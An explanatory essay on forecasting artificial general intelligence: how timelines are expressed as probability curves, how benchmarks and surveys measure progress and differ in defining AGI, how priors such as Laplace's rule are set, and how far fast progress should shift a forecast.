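# Whether rapid AI progress makes artificial general intelligence more likely, and how uncertain AGI timelines are judged

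## What an AGI forecast states

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds skilled humans at nearly all cognitive work. Benjamin Todd's *Do we already have AGI?* traces the term to Ben Goertzel, who introduced it around 2007 to contrast with "narrow" AI, such as chess programs. That same year, Marcus Hutter and Shane Legg published a paper that made the idea more precise. People still use the term loosely. When Anthropic released its model Claude Fable 5.2 in November 2026, the business-school professor Ethan Mollick called it "almost" AGI, or "jagged AGI", as the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*. Earlier that year, Todd had argued that the weaker models then available were not AGI on the most prominent definitions, because they were superhuman at some cognitive tasks but worse than almost all humans at others.

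People often argue that AGI is near because recent progress has been fast, and many published estimates put the chance of AGI by a given year at 40 or 50 percent. To judge such an estimate, readers need to know what event it refers to.

### A timeline is a curve

In this field, a timeline is a probability distribution over the date when AI reaches a defined milestone. Forecasters usually draw it as a cumulative curve F(t), the probability that AI has reached the milestone by the end of year t. The curve can never fall, and it need not reach 100%, because AI may never reach the milestone. The following invented example is for a forecaster writing at the start of 2027.

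| By the end of | Cumulative probability | Added in that year | Annual hazard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 6% | 6 points | 6.0% |
| 2028 | 14% | 8 points | 8.5% |
| 2029 | 23% | 9 points | 10.5% |
| 2030 | 32% | 9 points | 11.7% |
| 2031 | 40% | 8 points | 11.8% |
| 2032 | 47% | 7 points | 11.7% |
| 2033 | 53% | 6 points | 11.3% |

The probability by a fixed year stands in the second column: 32% by the end of 2030. The median date is the point where the curve crosses 50%, which here happens during 2033. The annual hazard is the chance that the event happens in a given year if it has not happened before:

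h(t) = [F(t) − F(t−1)] / [1 − F(t−1)]

For 2031, the hazard is (40 − 32) / (100 − 32), or 11.8%. This is slightly higher than in 2030, even though 2031 adds fewer points to the curve, because those points are divided by a smaller remaining probability. If the hazard is h every year, the curve after n years is 1 − (1 − h)^n. A constant hazard of 10% a year therefore gives 41% after five years, not 50%, and the median falls in the seventh year.

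A median alone doesn't show how widely a forecast is spread or whether it is skewed. Metaculus, a website that pools its users' predictions, has long run the question *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020). A copy from October 2025 shows a median of June 2033, with the middle half of the distribution running from October 2028 to June 2045. The early quartile was less than five years before the median, while the late quartile was twelve years after it. Quoting only "2033" leaves out the forecast's one-in-four chance that the first general AI system would not arrive by June 2045. An older copy of the question gave a 1.7% probability to dates after 2199.

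### Rapid progress in measured terms

Claims of rapid progress rest mostly on benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks with a fixed way of scoring. Once the leading models all score near 100% on a benchmark, it can no longer distinguish between them. To address this, the research institute Epoch AI combines scores from many benchmarks into one number per model, called the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Epoch fits a single statistical model to all the results and estimates each benchmark's difficulty using models that have taken several benchmarks. Success on a harder benchmark is then stronger evidence of capability. Epoch set the scale arbitrarily by assigning 130 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 150 to GPT-5, and the scale has no maximum. Scores are meaningful only relative to one another, but a ten-point gain should in theory be equally impressive anywhere on the scale.

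Reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering, appeared in September 2024. Epoch AI estimates that the top score on its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) has since risen by 14 points a year, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning training. At 14 points a year, a gain equal to the gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 takes about 17 months.

The other common measure is the time horizon, which is the length of task a model can complete at a stated success rate, based on how long the task takes a skilled human. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, estimates it from software tasks. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports that the longest horizon at an 80% success rate was 1.5 hours on 20 April 2026 and 3 hours 6 minutes on 8 May. The figure roughly doubled because METR added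 one new model, a preview of Anthropic's Mythos, not because capability doubled in three weeks. When Epoch launched its index, 5 ECI points corresponded roughly to a doubling of the METR horizon. If that still held, 14 points a year would mean almost three doublings, or about a sevenfold increase, but Epoch offers the correspondence only as an observation from that time.

Scores on individual tests also rose quickly in late 2026. Fable 5.2 scored 69.9% on the coding benchmark FrontierSWE v2, up from 56.3% for the previous version, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO*.

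These measures share the weaknesses of benchmarks. Epoch concedes the main one, which is that developers can make a model look more capable than it is by tuning it to particular tests. There is also no ECI score or time horizon that marks the point where AGI begins, so forecasters have to rely on someone's definition of the event, and people have defined it differently.

### The events that people call AGI

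The most carefully worded definition of AGI comes from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), the Forecasting Research Institute's repeated survey of AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters (people with a strong record of prediction). LEAP defines AGI as a commercially available system that, in every primarily non-physical occupation, outperforms the 90th-percentile human professional on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks. Running the system must cost no more than five times as much as the equivalent human labour. The system is compared with human performance in 2025, so the standard does not rise if professionals later improve, perhaps with the help of AI.

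Because the definition says "every," a single occupation in which AI falls short is enough to delay the date. The price ceiling may matter less. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) reports that, in OpenAI's own results, its November model, GPT-6.2 Astra, beat its predecessor on a test of multi-step professional work at less than a third of the cost. If costs keep falling like that, a system that failed only on price would soon meet the limit. A footnote to the institute's post defines the event differently, as outperforming "the top human performance" on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks, which is a higher bar than the 90th percentile. Strictly, the panelists forecast the year in which more than half of them will agree that such a system exists.

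Metaculus instead uses four concrete tests. Its question *When will the first general AI system be devised* requires a single unified system to pass a two-hour adversarial Turing test, in which human judges converse with it by text, image and audio and are instructed to ask difficult questions. The system must also answer questions well across many fields of expertise, solve job-interview programming problems, and show general robotic ability. *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review of forecasts from the careers charity 80,000 Hours, argues that these criteria are both too strict and too lax. Robotics trails the rest of AI, so a system could do remote jobs or help with science and still not qualify. A system could also pass while being unable to do most remote work, because none of the tests covers long projects or new scientific ideas. The robotics objection may be weakening. Fable 5.2 scored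 64.9% on RoboDojo, a benchmark with a simulated two-arm robot, up from its predecessor's 27.6%, according to the Hindustan Times report. However, robotics is easier in simulation, and the objection that the tests are too lax still stands.

Legg, whose 2007 paper helped fix the term AGI, now uses a scale rather than a single threshold. The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028* reports that he defines minimal AGI as an artificial agent that can handle the cognitive tasks most people typically perform. Full AGI covers the whole range of human cognition, including creating new scientific theories and symphonies, and he expects it three to six years after minimal AGI. Superintelligence lies beyond both. According to a profile at Frontier Voices, his test for minimal AGI is that the AI no longer fails at things we would be surprised to see a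 person fail at. Legg had earlier defined AGI in a similar way, as beating typical human performance on virtually all the cognitive tasks that people can typically do. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus objected that this subtly redefined AGI and moved the goalposts from where the two men had publicly discussed them the year before. He has a point, at least about comparisons over time. An old forecast of AGI and a new forecast of minimal AGI may differ because the definition has become easier to meet.

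The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, mostly avoids the term AGI and names milestones on the way to and past it. Its *AI Futures Model* (2025) starts from the Automated Coder, which fully automates coding, and runs up to superintelligence, which is much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks. The group's later work often uses two milestones in between. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) defines the Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) as arriving roughly when a company would rather fire all its human researchers and rely on AI researchers alone than have the best human researchers in the world and no AI. Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) is better than top human experts at virtually all tasks, and could automate all white-collar work.

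*What Indicators Should We Watch to Disambiguate AGI Timelines?* defines AGI economically, as AI that can replace humans cost-effectively at more than 95% of economic activity, including jobs that do not exist yet. Systems that would impress everybody but still not count as AGI show most clearly how far apart these events are.

| Event | Human standard | A system that would not count |
|---|---|---|
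| LEAP's AGI | 90th-percentile professional of 2025 | Beats every professional at every desk job, at six times their cost |
| Metaculus's general AI system | Four fixed tests | Does any remote job, but cannot control a robot well |
| Legg's minimal AGI | What most people can do | Proves new theorems, but bungles routine tasks that most people manage |
| SAR | The best AI researchers | Outdoes top lawyers, doctors and analysts, but needs people to choose which AI experiments to run |
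| TED-AI | Top experts at virtually all tasks | Beats the ordinary professional in every field, but not the leading ones |
| AGI as 95% of economic activity | Cost-effective replacement | Takes over all office work, but leaves building and nursing to people |

Only some of these events include others. TED-AI should include the ability to do AI research, but a SAR could be poor at other tasks, such as vision, and fall well short of TED-AI. The Metaculus system is hard to rank against either because its definition includes a robotics requirement. If event A cannot happen without event B, then B must be at least as likely as A to have happened by any given date, and B's median date can be no later than A's. Forecasters who are asked about such pairs should follow this rule, but in the largest survey of AI researchers they did not.

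### Tasks and occupations

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports a survey that the research group AI Impacts ran in October 2023. The group wrote to researchers who had published at any of six leading AI venues in 2022, offered a $50 reward, and received 2,778 responses, or 15% of the working addresses. It randomly assigned the questions each person saw.

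One group of 1,714 respondents answered a question about "high-level machine intelligence", reached when unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Another 774 answered about "full automation of labor", reached when machines could be built to carry out any occupation better and more cheaply than human workers. Both groups were told to consider feasibility, not adoption, and to ignore anything for which being human is an advantage in itself, such as sitting on a jury. Each respondent gave three points, each pairing a year with a probability. Grace and colleagues fitted a smooth curve (a gamma distribution) to each person's points and averaged the curves.

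The averaged curve for all tasks crosses 50% in 2047, and the one for all occupations crosses it 69 years later, in 2116. An occupation seems to be a bundle of tasks, so if machines can do every task, they can do every occupation, and the date for occupations should be no later than the date for tasks. The later date for occupations also appeared in the two earlier rounds, so it was not peculiar to 2023.

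| Survey | 50% date, all tasks | 50% date, all occupations | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2138 | 77 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |

*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), the report on the first round, draws on responses from 352 researchers and already describes the two questions as logically similar.

Grace and colleagues say they do not know what causes the gap, but they offer several possible explanations. It could be a pure framing effect, in which people answer differently when the same event is described in two ways. Or people may think of an occupation as more than its tasks. Only the question about tasks asked people to assume that science would continue "without major negative disruption", so the group asked about occupations could allow for wars and collapses. That group also first had to consider truck drivers,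 surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers one at a time, and then name an occupation likely to be among the last to be automated. Thinking through these examples may have led them to give later dates. Some respondents may also have assumed that occupations involve physical work in a way that tasks do not, or considered adoption despite the instruction not to.

80,000 Hours is also puzzled, and wonders whether respondents pictured a world in which machines do everything better but humans keep a few jobs, such as the priesthood. That reading conflicts with the instruction about jury members, although respondents may have skimmed it. The physical-work explanation also looks doubtful because, when respondents named an occupation likely to be among the last to be automated, they chose work like their own more often than manual work such as plumbing. The largest category was "Computer and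 Mathematical", with 91 answers, followed by the sciences with 77.

Averaging may account for part of the gap. At the 10% level the two curves are only ten years apart (2027 and 2037), but an averaged curve reaches 50% very late if a large minority thinks the event practically impossible. Suppose, for example, that 40% of a group answer "never". The average then cannot exceed 60%, and it reaches 50% only once the other respondents are 83% sure. If one wording drew moderately more of these sceptics than the other, the gap would widen far more at the 50% level than at the 10% level. This would explain why the gap is so wide in the middle of the curve, but not why one wording would attract more sceptics.

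A second wording effect in the survey is smaller but in a way more troubling, because the event being forecast stays the same. Half the respondents received fixed probabilities of 10%, 50% and 90% and gave the year in which they would assign each one. The other half received fixed years and gave probabilities. A person with a settled view would produce the same probability curve either way. For high-level machine intelligence, however, the fixed-probability group reached 50% after 17 years and the fixed-year group after 34. The headline date of 2047 comes from giving the two groups equal weight. Grace and colleagues do not know which version is more accurate, and they count such effects as evidence against the accuracy of the aggregate forecasts.

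Some shifts of this kind are reasonable. *Forecasting Transformative AI* (Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee, 2019) reports a 2018 survey at three AI conferences. The median forecast gave even odds that AI could automate 90% of the tasks people are paid to do within 25 years, and 99% within 50 years. These forecasts are consistent, since automating 99% of tasks is harder than automating 90%. They also show how much a forecast date can depend on the last few percent of human work, where definitions of AGI differ and a phrase like "nearly all" is vaguest.

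### Event, date and condition

A forecast that others can check or compare must specify an event, a date and a condition. The definitions above cover the event, but not who decides whether it has happened. For its weaker question on general AI, Metaculus accepts either a direct demonstration or a confident and credible statement by the developers. If there is a dispute, the question's author and two AI experts vote.

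"By 2030" can mean by the start of the year or by the end, and in the invented curve above the probability is 23% at the start and 32% at the end. Forecasts also differ in which event sets the date. Grace and colleagues asked when machines could do the work, whether or not anyone deploys them. LEAP counts a system once it is on sale (and the panel agrees), and the weaker Metaculus question counts it once a public report first describes it. If a laboratory kept a powerful model to itself for a year, the date under Grace and colleagues' definition would be a year earlier than under the other two.

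Readers overlook a forecast's condition more often than its other parts. A conditional forecast is a probability or date that applies only if a stated assumption is true. Lifland and colleagues, for example, forecast SAR assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown. To get an overall probability, one also needs the chance of a slowdown and the chance of the event if a slowdown happens. If, for illustration, the event has a 50% chance without a slowdown and a 10% chance with one, and a slowdown has a 30% chance, the overall probability is 0.7 × 50% + 0.3 × 10%, or 38%.

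In LEAP's spring 2026 results, the median expert gave 2050 as the date for AGI, with quartiles at 2039 and 2065, assuming that AGI arrives before 2100. The median expert gave that assumption an 80% chance. Adjusting for it gives a probability of AGI of roughly 20% by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065, which puts the unconditional 50% date in the late 2050s. These figures are rough because they multiply the medians of two separate questions, and no single panelist necessarily holds that exact view. Summarizing the results as "experts expect AGI by 2050" leaves out the condition and overstates the roughly 40% chance they imply.

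## Setting a starting probability

Someone who infers from fast progress that AGI is near is revising an earlier belief, so their conclusion depends partly on that belief. Given the same evidence, a forecaster who starts at 3% will reach a very different estimate from one who starts at 12%. Statisticians call this starting number a prior, meaning the probability a person assigns before considering the evidence in question. Forecasters who don't explicitly set a prior still rely on one that others can't examine.

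In *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, Davidson (2021) imagines someone who went into isolation in 1956, the year of the Dartmouth conference that founded AI as a field. Each year since, this person has learned only how many people work on AI, how much computing they use, and that nobody has built AGI. Davidson asks what probability this person should give to AGI by some later date. Davidson defines AGI as computer programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, for no more money.

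### The rule of succession

The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace asked how likely the sun is to rise tomorrow if all we know is that it has risen every day so far. He treated each day as a trial with the same unknown chance of success. For AGI, each year of research is a trial, and so far every trial has failed.

Imagine that before research began, the forecaster had already seen one success and v failures. The chance of success on the first real trial is then 1/(v + 1). Each real failure adds one to the denominator, so after n failures the chance that the next trial also fails is (v + n)/(v + n + 1). Multiplying these chances over the next m trials gives:

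(v + n)/(v + n + 1) × (v + n + 1)/(v + n + 2) × … × (v + n + m − 1)/(v + n + m) = (v + n)/(v + n + m)

Each denominator cancels the numerator after it. Subtracting the result from 1 gives the rule:

P(success in the next m trials after n failures) = m/(v + n + m)

The number v expresses how hard the forecaster takes the problem to be. With no failures yet, the chance of success within v trials is v/(v + v), or one half, so v is the number of years of work at which the forecaster would originally have expected even odds. Laplace's own rule has v = 1. By the end of 2026, 70 years had passed since 1956, which gives these chances of AGI in the following ten years:

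| v | Chance in the first year of research | Chance of AGI in 2027–2036 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | 12.3% |
| 49 | 1/50 | 7.8% |
| 99 | 1/100 | 5.6% |
| 299 | 1/300 | 2.6% |
| 999 | 1/1,000 | 0.9% |

Laplace's version is hard to accept here. It implies that in 1956 the founders of the field should have given themselves a 50% chance of AGI within a year and 91% within ten. If a trial is a month instead of a year, the ten-year figure becomes 99%. Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022), a guide to the method, points out that the rule leaves out even the common-sense idea that people rarely build a transformative technology in the first year of trying. A larger v accounts for this. It also removes the dependence on the unit of time, provided the forecaster rescales v. For example, 299 years is 3,588 months, and both give 2.6%.

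Under this formula, seventy years of failed attempts should change people's estimates less if they expected a long wait from the start. With v = 299, the failures lower the yearly chance by about a fifth, from 1/300 to 1/370, whereas with v = 1, which represents an expectation of quick success, they lower it from 1/2 to 1/72. After seventy failures, the chance of AGI in 2027–2036 can't exceed 10/80, or 12.5%, however small v is.

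### How hard to assume the problem is

Almost everything now depends on v. Davidson chooses it using four reference classes, which are groups of past cases similar to the one in question.

| Reference class | First-year chance it suggests | Davidson's view of it |
|---|---|---|
| Ambitious, feasible technology that a serious scientific field is trying to build | Above 1/3,000; conservative estimate 1/300, optimistic 1/50 | Most informative |
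| Technology that transforms work and society | Below 1/130 | Somewhat informative |
| High-impact technology that a field was trying to build in 2020 | Below 1/100, or below 1/300 on a stricter assumption | Weakly informative |
| Notable mathematical conjectures | About 1/170 | Least informative |

For the ambitious technologies, Davidson lists 11 successes with a median completion time of 75 years. Because the list leaves out projects that failed, his conservative estimate is much lower than his optimistic one. The best data come from the mathematical conjectures, but proving a theorem may have little in common with building AGI. He calls all four arguments fairly weak and says a reasonable person's numbers could differ from his by a factor of three or more. He settles on a starting probability of 1/300, with a range from 1/1,000 to 1/100.

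When he wrote, 64 years had passed without AGI and 16 remained until the end of 2036, so a first-year chance of 1/300 gave a 16/379, or about 4%, chance of AGI by then. Epoch AI's guide mistakenly gives this 4% as the first-year chance. The starting year matters much less. Counting from 1945, when the first digital computer was built, gives 4.1%, and counting from 2000 gives 4.8%.

A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* called the approach useless because a "first trial" is not clearly defined and has no sensible probability. The complaint about the wording is fair, since nobody can say what it would have meant to try for AGI once in 1957. The arithmetic still works, because a forecaster can choose v by asking how many years of work would have given a 50% chance of AGI. However, the commenter is right that no data determine that number.

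### Counting effort instead of years

A year in which thousands of people work on AI should count for more than a year in which a few dozen do. Davidson therefore also defines a trial as a 1% increase in the field's total researcher-years. He uses percentages because he doesn't know, even roughly, how much effort AGI requires. On this scale, going from 10,000 researcher-years to 20,000 counts as much as going from 100,000 to 200,000.

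To connect the two scales, he assumes that the calendar-year figures suit a field growing at 4.3% a year, the average growth of American research effort from 1930 to 2014. AI has grown faster. Over the 20 years before his report, the number of peer-reviewed AI papers rose by about 11% a year. One year of 11% growth contains as many 1% steps as about 2.5 years of 4.3% growth. If k is this ratio, the rule becomes:

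P = km/(v + kn + km)

With v = 299 and k = 2.5, the chance of AGI by 2036, as seen from 2020, is 40/(299 + 160 + 40), or 8%, twice the calendar-year figure. Growth of 3% a year would give 3.2%, and growth of 21% would give 11%. Seen from the end of 2026, the same inputs give 5% by 2036, compared with 2.6% using calendar years. The probability rises because the field is growing, and the calculation uses no evidence about what AI systems can do.

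Steady growth can't raise the chance above the 12.5% ceiling, because k multiplies the past failures as well as the future trials. An increase in the growth rate would raise the ceiling. For illustration, if total effort grew by 11% a year until 2026 and then by 30% a year, the chance by 2036 would be about 12% even with v = 299, and the ceiling would be 26%. A slowdown in growth would lower both.

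The third kind of trial is a 1% increase in the most compute (the amount of calculation) that anyone has used to develop a single AI system. Compute has grown much faster than the number of researchers. Davidson estimates that the price of compute fell by a factor of 100 billion between 1956 and 2020, while spending on the largest training run reached about $4.6 million with the language model GPT-3. To convert between compute and research, he uses progress on a standard image-recognition test. Better algorithms had cut the compute needed for the test 44-fold in seven years, or about five and a half halvings, while total research effort roughly doubled. One doubling of research therefore seemed to have about the same effect as five doublings of compute.

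At that rate, the chance of AGI by 2036 is 7% if the largest training run in 2036 costs $100 million and 13% if it costs $100 billion. His central estimate based on compute is higher, at 15%, mainly because he gives weight to versions with few past failures, where the count starts only once developers used roughly the compute needed to run a human brain for two weeks.

| What counts as a trial | Low | Central | High |
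|---|---|---|---|
| A calendar year | 1.5% | 4% | 9% |
| 1% more researcher-years | 2% | 8% | 15% |
| 1% more compute in the largest run | 2% | 15% | 25% |

To combine the three, Davidson gives each a starting weight of 30% and leaves 10% for the possibility that AGI is impossible. He then shifts weight away from the versions that had given AGI the highest probability of arriving by 2020. The result is an 8% probability of AGI by 2036, with a range from 1% to 18%, and a 20% probability by 2100.

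The 8% needs updating because it is an estimate as of the end of 2020. Davidson also calculated that it would fall to 4.6% if 2025 passed without AGI. That is the better starting probability, although it still relies on his 2021 projections of growth in researchers and compute.

### Multiplying the necessary steps

A forecaster can also list the steps required for AGI, estimate the probability of each step assuming the earlier ones have succeeded, and multiply the probabilities. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, 2023) uses this method. Ari Allyn-Feuer, who directed AI products at the drug company GSK, and Ted Sanders, a research engineer at OpenAI, wrote it for an essay contest whose judges put the chance of AGI by 2043 between about 10% and 45%.

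| Step, by 2043 | Probability | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Someone invents algorithms for transformative AGI | 60% | Progress is promising, but nobody knows how to do it |
| AGIs learn faster than humans | 40% | Many skills take people years of step-by-step feedback |
| Running an AGI costs under $25 an hour per human equivalent | 16% | Hardware is about 100,000 times less cost-efficient than the brain |
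| Cheap, good robots exist at scale | 60% | Basic tasks remain unsolved after decades |
| Production of chips and power grows massively | 46% | AGI may need anything from 100,000 silicon wafers to a billion |
| Human regulation doesn't derail progress | 70% | Unrest and security fears would push governments to act |
| AI itself doesn't cause a delay | 90% | A costly superintelligence might advise caution |
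| Wars don't derail progress | 70% | China may invade Taiwan, and rivals may lash out |
| Pandemics don't derail progress | 90% | Engineered pandemics become more likely |
| Severe depressions don't derail progress | 95% | One is unlikely, and it might not cause enough delay |

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders multiply ten probabilities and get 0.4%. They concede that multiplying so many almost guarantees a low answer. Ten steps at 80% each give 11%, and a forecaster would have to give every step 93% to reach 50%.

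The most serious objection is that the steps tend to succeed or fail together. Suppose there is a 20% chance that AI is fairly easy and each of ten steps has a 90% chance of success, and an 80% chance that AI is hard and each step has a 50% chance. Each step then has a 58% chance overall, and multiplying the ten chances together gives 0.4%. But the true chance that all ten succeed is 7%, nearly all of it from the case where AI is easy. Each success makes that case more likely, so after nine successes the right probability for the tenth step is 89%, not 58%.

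Allyn-Feuer and Sanders reply that their probabilities are already conditional. In a world on course for AGI, they expect chip factories and power plants to be built much faster than otherwise, but also higher risks of war and regulation. In principle this answers the objection, because multiplying conditional probabilities gives the right result however closely the steps are linked. But they may not have adjusted their numbers enough. Their 60% for robots assumes that AGI already exists, learns faster than people and works for less than $25 an hour. With that much cheap engineering labour available, 60% seems low.

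In his appendices, Davidson uses Laplace's generous v = 1 and finds a 20% chance of AGI by 2036 if one unsolved problem remains and 0.8% if three independent ones do. The 0.8% would be the same if AGI had begun as a thousand problems and researchers had solved 997 of them, because under independence those successes are no evidence about the last three. When he assumes that AGI has several parts but leaves open how many remain unsolved, the probability by 2036 is slightly higher than in his one-part model. A long list of requirements therefore leads to a low estimate only if several of them are unsolved and unrelated.

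Critics can also object that the list leaves out routes to AGI. Very efficient algorithms would reduce the need for new chip factories, and early AI that could do research might solve the robotics problem itself. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders answer that they kept the steps generic, and that their one firm technical commitment is to AGI running on semiconductor chips. They allow for software that needs far less computation than the brain, but they doubt that AI will rapidly speed up hardware progress. The list also handles timing awkwardly. A five-year war would push AGI due in 2042 past the 2043 deadline, but AGI that was nearly ready in 2032 could still arrive in time. They partly allow for this by assuming that only half of severe depressions would delay AGI past 2043, but one number per step can't show how much an early success would help the later steps.

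Allyn-Feuer and Sanders also use a demanding definition. The contest asked about AI that people can quickly and affordably train to do nearly all valuable tasks at roughly human cost or less. They take this to mean systems already deployed at scale, including robots, so a system that outperformed every professional at desk work would not qualify. The definition explains only part of their low estimate, since removing the steps for robots and mass production raises it from 0.4% to 1.4%.

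Events since 2023 have not completed any of the ten steps, but they have weakened the case for some of the low probabilities. The cost estimate looks the most doubtful. It uses the computation in a human brain as the best guide to what AGI needs, yet models already complete software tasks that take skilled people hours, and the cost of using AI for professional work has been falling. Robots have improved sharply in simulation, but that falls short of cheap robots in factories and homes. No war, pandemic or depression has stopped AI development, but only three of the forecast's twenty years have passed.

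If a critic gives algorithms, learning speed and cost a probability of 100% each, the remaining seven steps still multiply to 10%. Much of the disagreement with Allyn-Feuer and Sanders is therefore about factories, robots and politics, and the latest models' test scores have little bearing on those.

### How far a prior can go

The choice of reference class can change the answer more than any refinement of the formula. Davidson's reviewers suggested several other classes, including ancient ambitions (such as immortality and turning lead into gold) and the time between first imagining a technology and building it. Even within that last class, the examples lead to very different probabilities, and the mathematics can't show which one AGI resembles. Computers took about a century from Charles Babbage to Alan Turing, and v = 100 gives a 5.6% chance of AGI in 2027–2036. Flight took about 2,000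 years from the ancient Greeks to the Wright brothers, and v = 2,000 gives a 0.5% chance over the same period.

A prior helps check what a forecast is based on. Counting years since 1956, no choice of v gives AGI more than a 12.5% chance by 2036. Starting the count in 2000 raises that limit to 28%, but only for someone who thought AGI would be very easy. Anyone who gives AGI a 40 or 50% chance by 2036 must therefore be relying on something else, such as a sharp acceleration in effort and compute or evidence of what AI systems can now do.

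## Whether fast progress is evidence that AGI is near

The evidence that people most often add to a prior is the pace of recent progress. Getting from that pace to a date takes three premises:

1. AI capabilities are rising fast.
2. AGI lies a finite distance further along the same path.
3. The pace will last long enough to cover that distance.

Benchmarks support the claim that AI is progressing quickly, at least on the tasks they contain. They don't measure how much progress remains before AGI, and without knowing that, we can't use the rate of progress to work out when AGI will arrive.

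A model by Davidson shows how much the case for near AGI depends on the estimate of how far there is to go. The model used the human brain's computation to estimate how much training AGI would need. According to the AI Futures Project, it put AGI in 2040 with his original settings. Compute and algorithms then improved faster than he had expected, and with newer data the same model gives dates in the late 2020s or early 2030s. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* describes a 2025 check by John Crox, who found that Davidson and Ajeya Cotra had both underestimated the yearly growth of effective compute (training compute multiplied by the gain from better algorithms). Cotra's 2020 report had used the same comparison with the brain and arrived at 2050. The faster growth brings AGI forward by about a decade for anyone who accepts that comparison, but someone who thinks the brain's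 computation says little about what AGI requires can accept all of Crox's corrections without changing their forecast.

### Sooner, or at all

People often run together two conclusions: that AGI will come sooner, and that it is more likely to come at all. The probability of AGI by some year T depends on both:

P(AGI by T) = P(AGI ever) × P(AGI by T, if it ever comes)

Suppose a forecaster gives AGI an 80% chance of ever arriving and, if it does, a 25% chance of arriving by 2036. The overall chance by 2036 is 20%. If fast progress convinces the forecaster to double the 25%, the overall chance rises to 40%. If it instead makes the forecaster certain that AGI will come eventually, but leaves the 25% unchanged, the overall chance rises only to 25%. A large change in a near-term forecast therefore has to come mostly from timing. Evidence that AGI will arrive at all would be different, such as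 a machine doing something that critics had called impossible in principle, even if it did so slowly.

The same confusion arises when forecasts move later. In April 2025 the AI Futures Project published AI 2027, a scenario in which AI companies automate their own research during 2027 and superintelligence soon follows. By that November its lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, said "around 2030", and Marcus, in *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed*, concluded that policymakers and investors had been building around a myth. But Kokotajlo's median was 2028 when he published, so it had slipped by about two years, which is a reason to expect AGI later but little reason to think it a myth. According to the AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026), several newspapers made the slip look longer by comparing the most likely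 year in the old forecast with a median or a model output in the new one. The group still believed that people will eventually build AGI and might do so soon.

### How far evidence should move a forecast

Bayes' rule gives the size of the move, and it is simplest in odds. A probability p corresponds to odds of p/(1 − p), so 30% is 0.3/0.7, or 0.43. The rule is:

odds after the evidence = odds before × likelihood ratio

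The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is if AGI is near than if it is far. Here, "near" means by the end of 2036. A ratio of 2 raises odds of 0.43 (a 30% probability) to 0.86, which is a probability of 0.86/1.86, or 46%. The table also uses a starting probability of 4.6%, Davidson's prior for 2036 after adjusting for the years up to 2025.

| Likelihood ratio | Starting from 30% | Starting from 4.6% |
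|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 4.6% |
| 2 | 46% | 9% |
| 4 | 63% | 16% |
| 20 | 90% | 49% |

Someone who starts from Davidson's estimate and ends at 50% is claiming that everything they have learned about AI is about 21 times as probable if AGI arrives by 2036 as if it doesn't. That is a strong claim, but it may be defensible, because Davidson's isolated forecaster has seen none of AI's achievements, so the whole record would be new evidence.

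Most forecasters aren't in that position, because their 30% already includes a belief that AI is improving quickly. They can't count the same fact again each time a new model confirms it. For example, a forecaster at 30% might write down the following expectations before the year begins (the numbers are invented).

| Pace over the year | Chance if AGI is near | Chance if AGI is far | Likelihood ratio | Probability of AGI afterwards |
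|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slower than recent years | 10% | 30% | 1/3 | 12.5% |
| As fast as recent years | 50% | 50% | 1 | 30% |
| Faster than recent years | 40% | 20% | 2 | 46% |

If AI progresses as fast over the year as it has in recent years, the forecast doesn't change, however impressive the new models are. Before the year starts, the forecaster gives the three outcomes overall chances of 24%, 50% and 26%. Weighted by those chances, the probabilities in the last column average exactly 30%, which is the starting forecast. The weighted average of possible later forecasts always equals the current one, so a forecaster who expects to be more confident of AGI next year should be more confident now.

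Evidence that a forecaster expected can only slightly raise their probability that AGI is near. The new probability can't exceed the old one divided by the chance the forecaster had given that evidence. If they had given fast progress a 90% chance, seeing it can raise a 30% probability to 33% at most. A large increase requires surprising evidence, but not all surprising evidence justifies one. For example, a model might score far above expectations because the test answers had leaked into its training data, which is about as likely whether AGI is near or far.

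Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, has revised his timelines in both directions by comparing progress with what he expected. AI improved quickly in 2025, yet in Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) he lowered his chance of seeing full automation of AI research before 2028. He had thought unusually fast progress was quite plausible that year, and it hadn't happened. He saw a reasonable case that the same observations should raise the chance of automation by 2033, because they made a quick and steady trend more believable, but he judged the reasons for moving later to be stronger. In 2026 he moved toward shorter timelines. In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, he explains that two models, Opus 4.5 and Codex 5.2, had performed well above his expectations on software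 engineering (SWE). He gave that little weight on its own, since some models are bound to be large jumps. He changed his view because the next model, Opus 4.6, beat his expectations again after he had already raised them.

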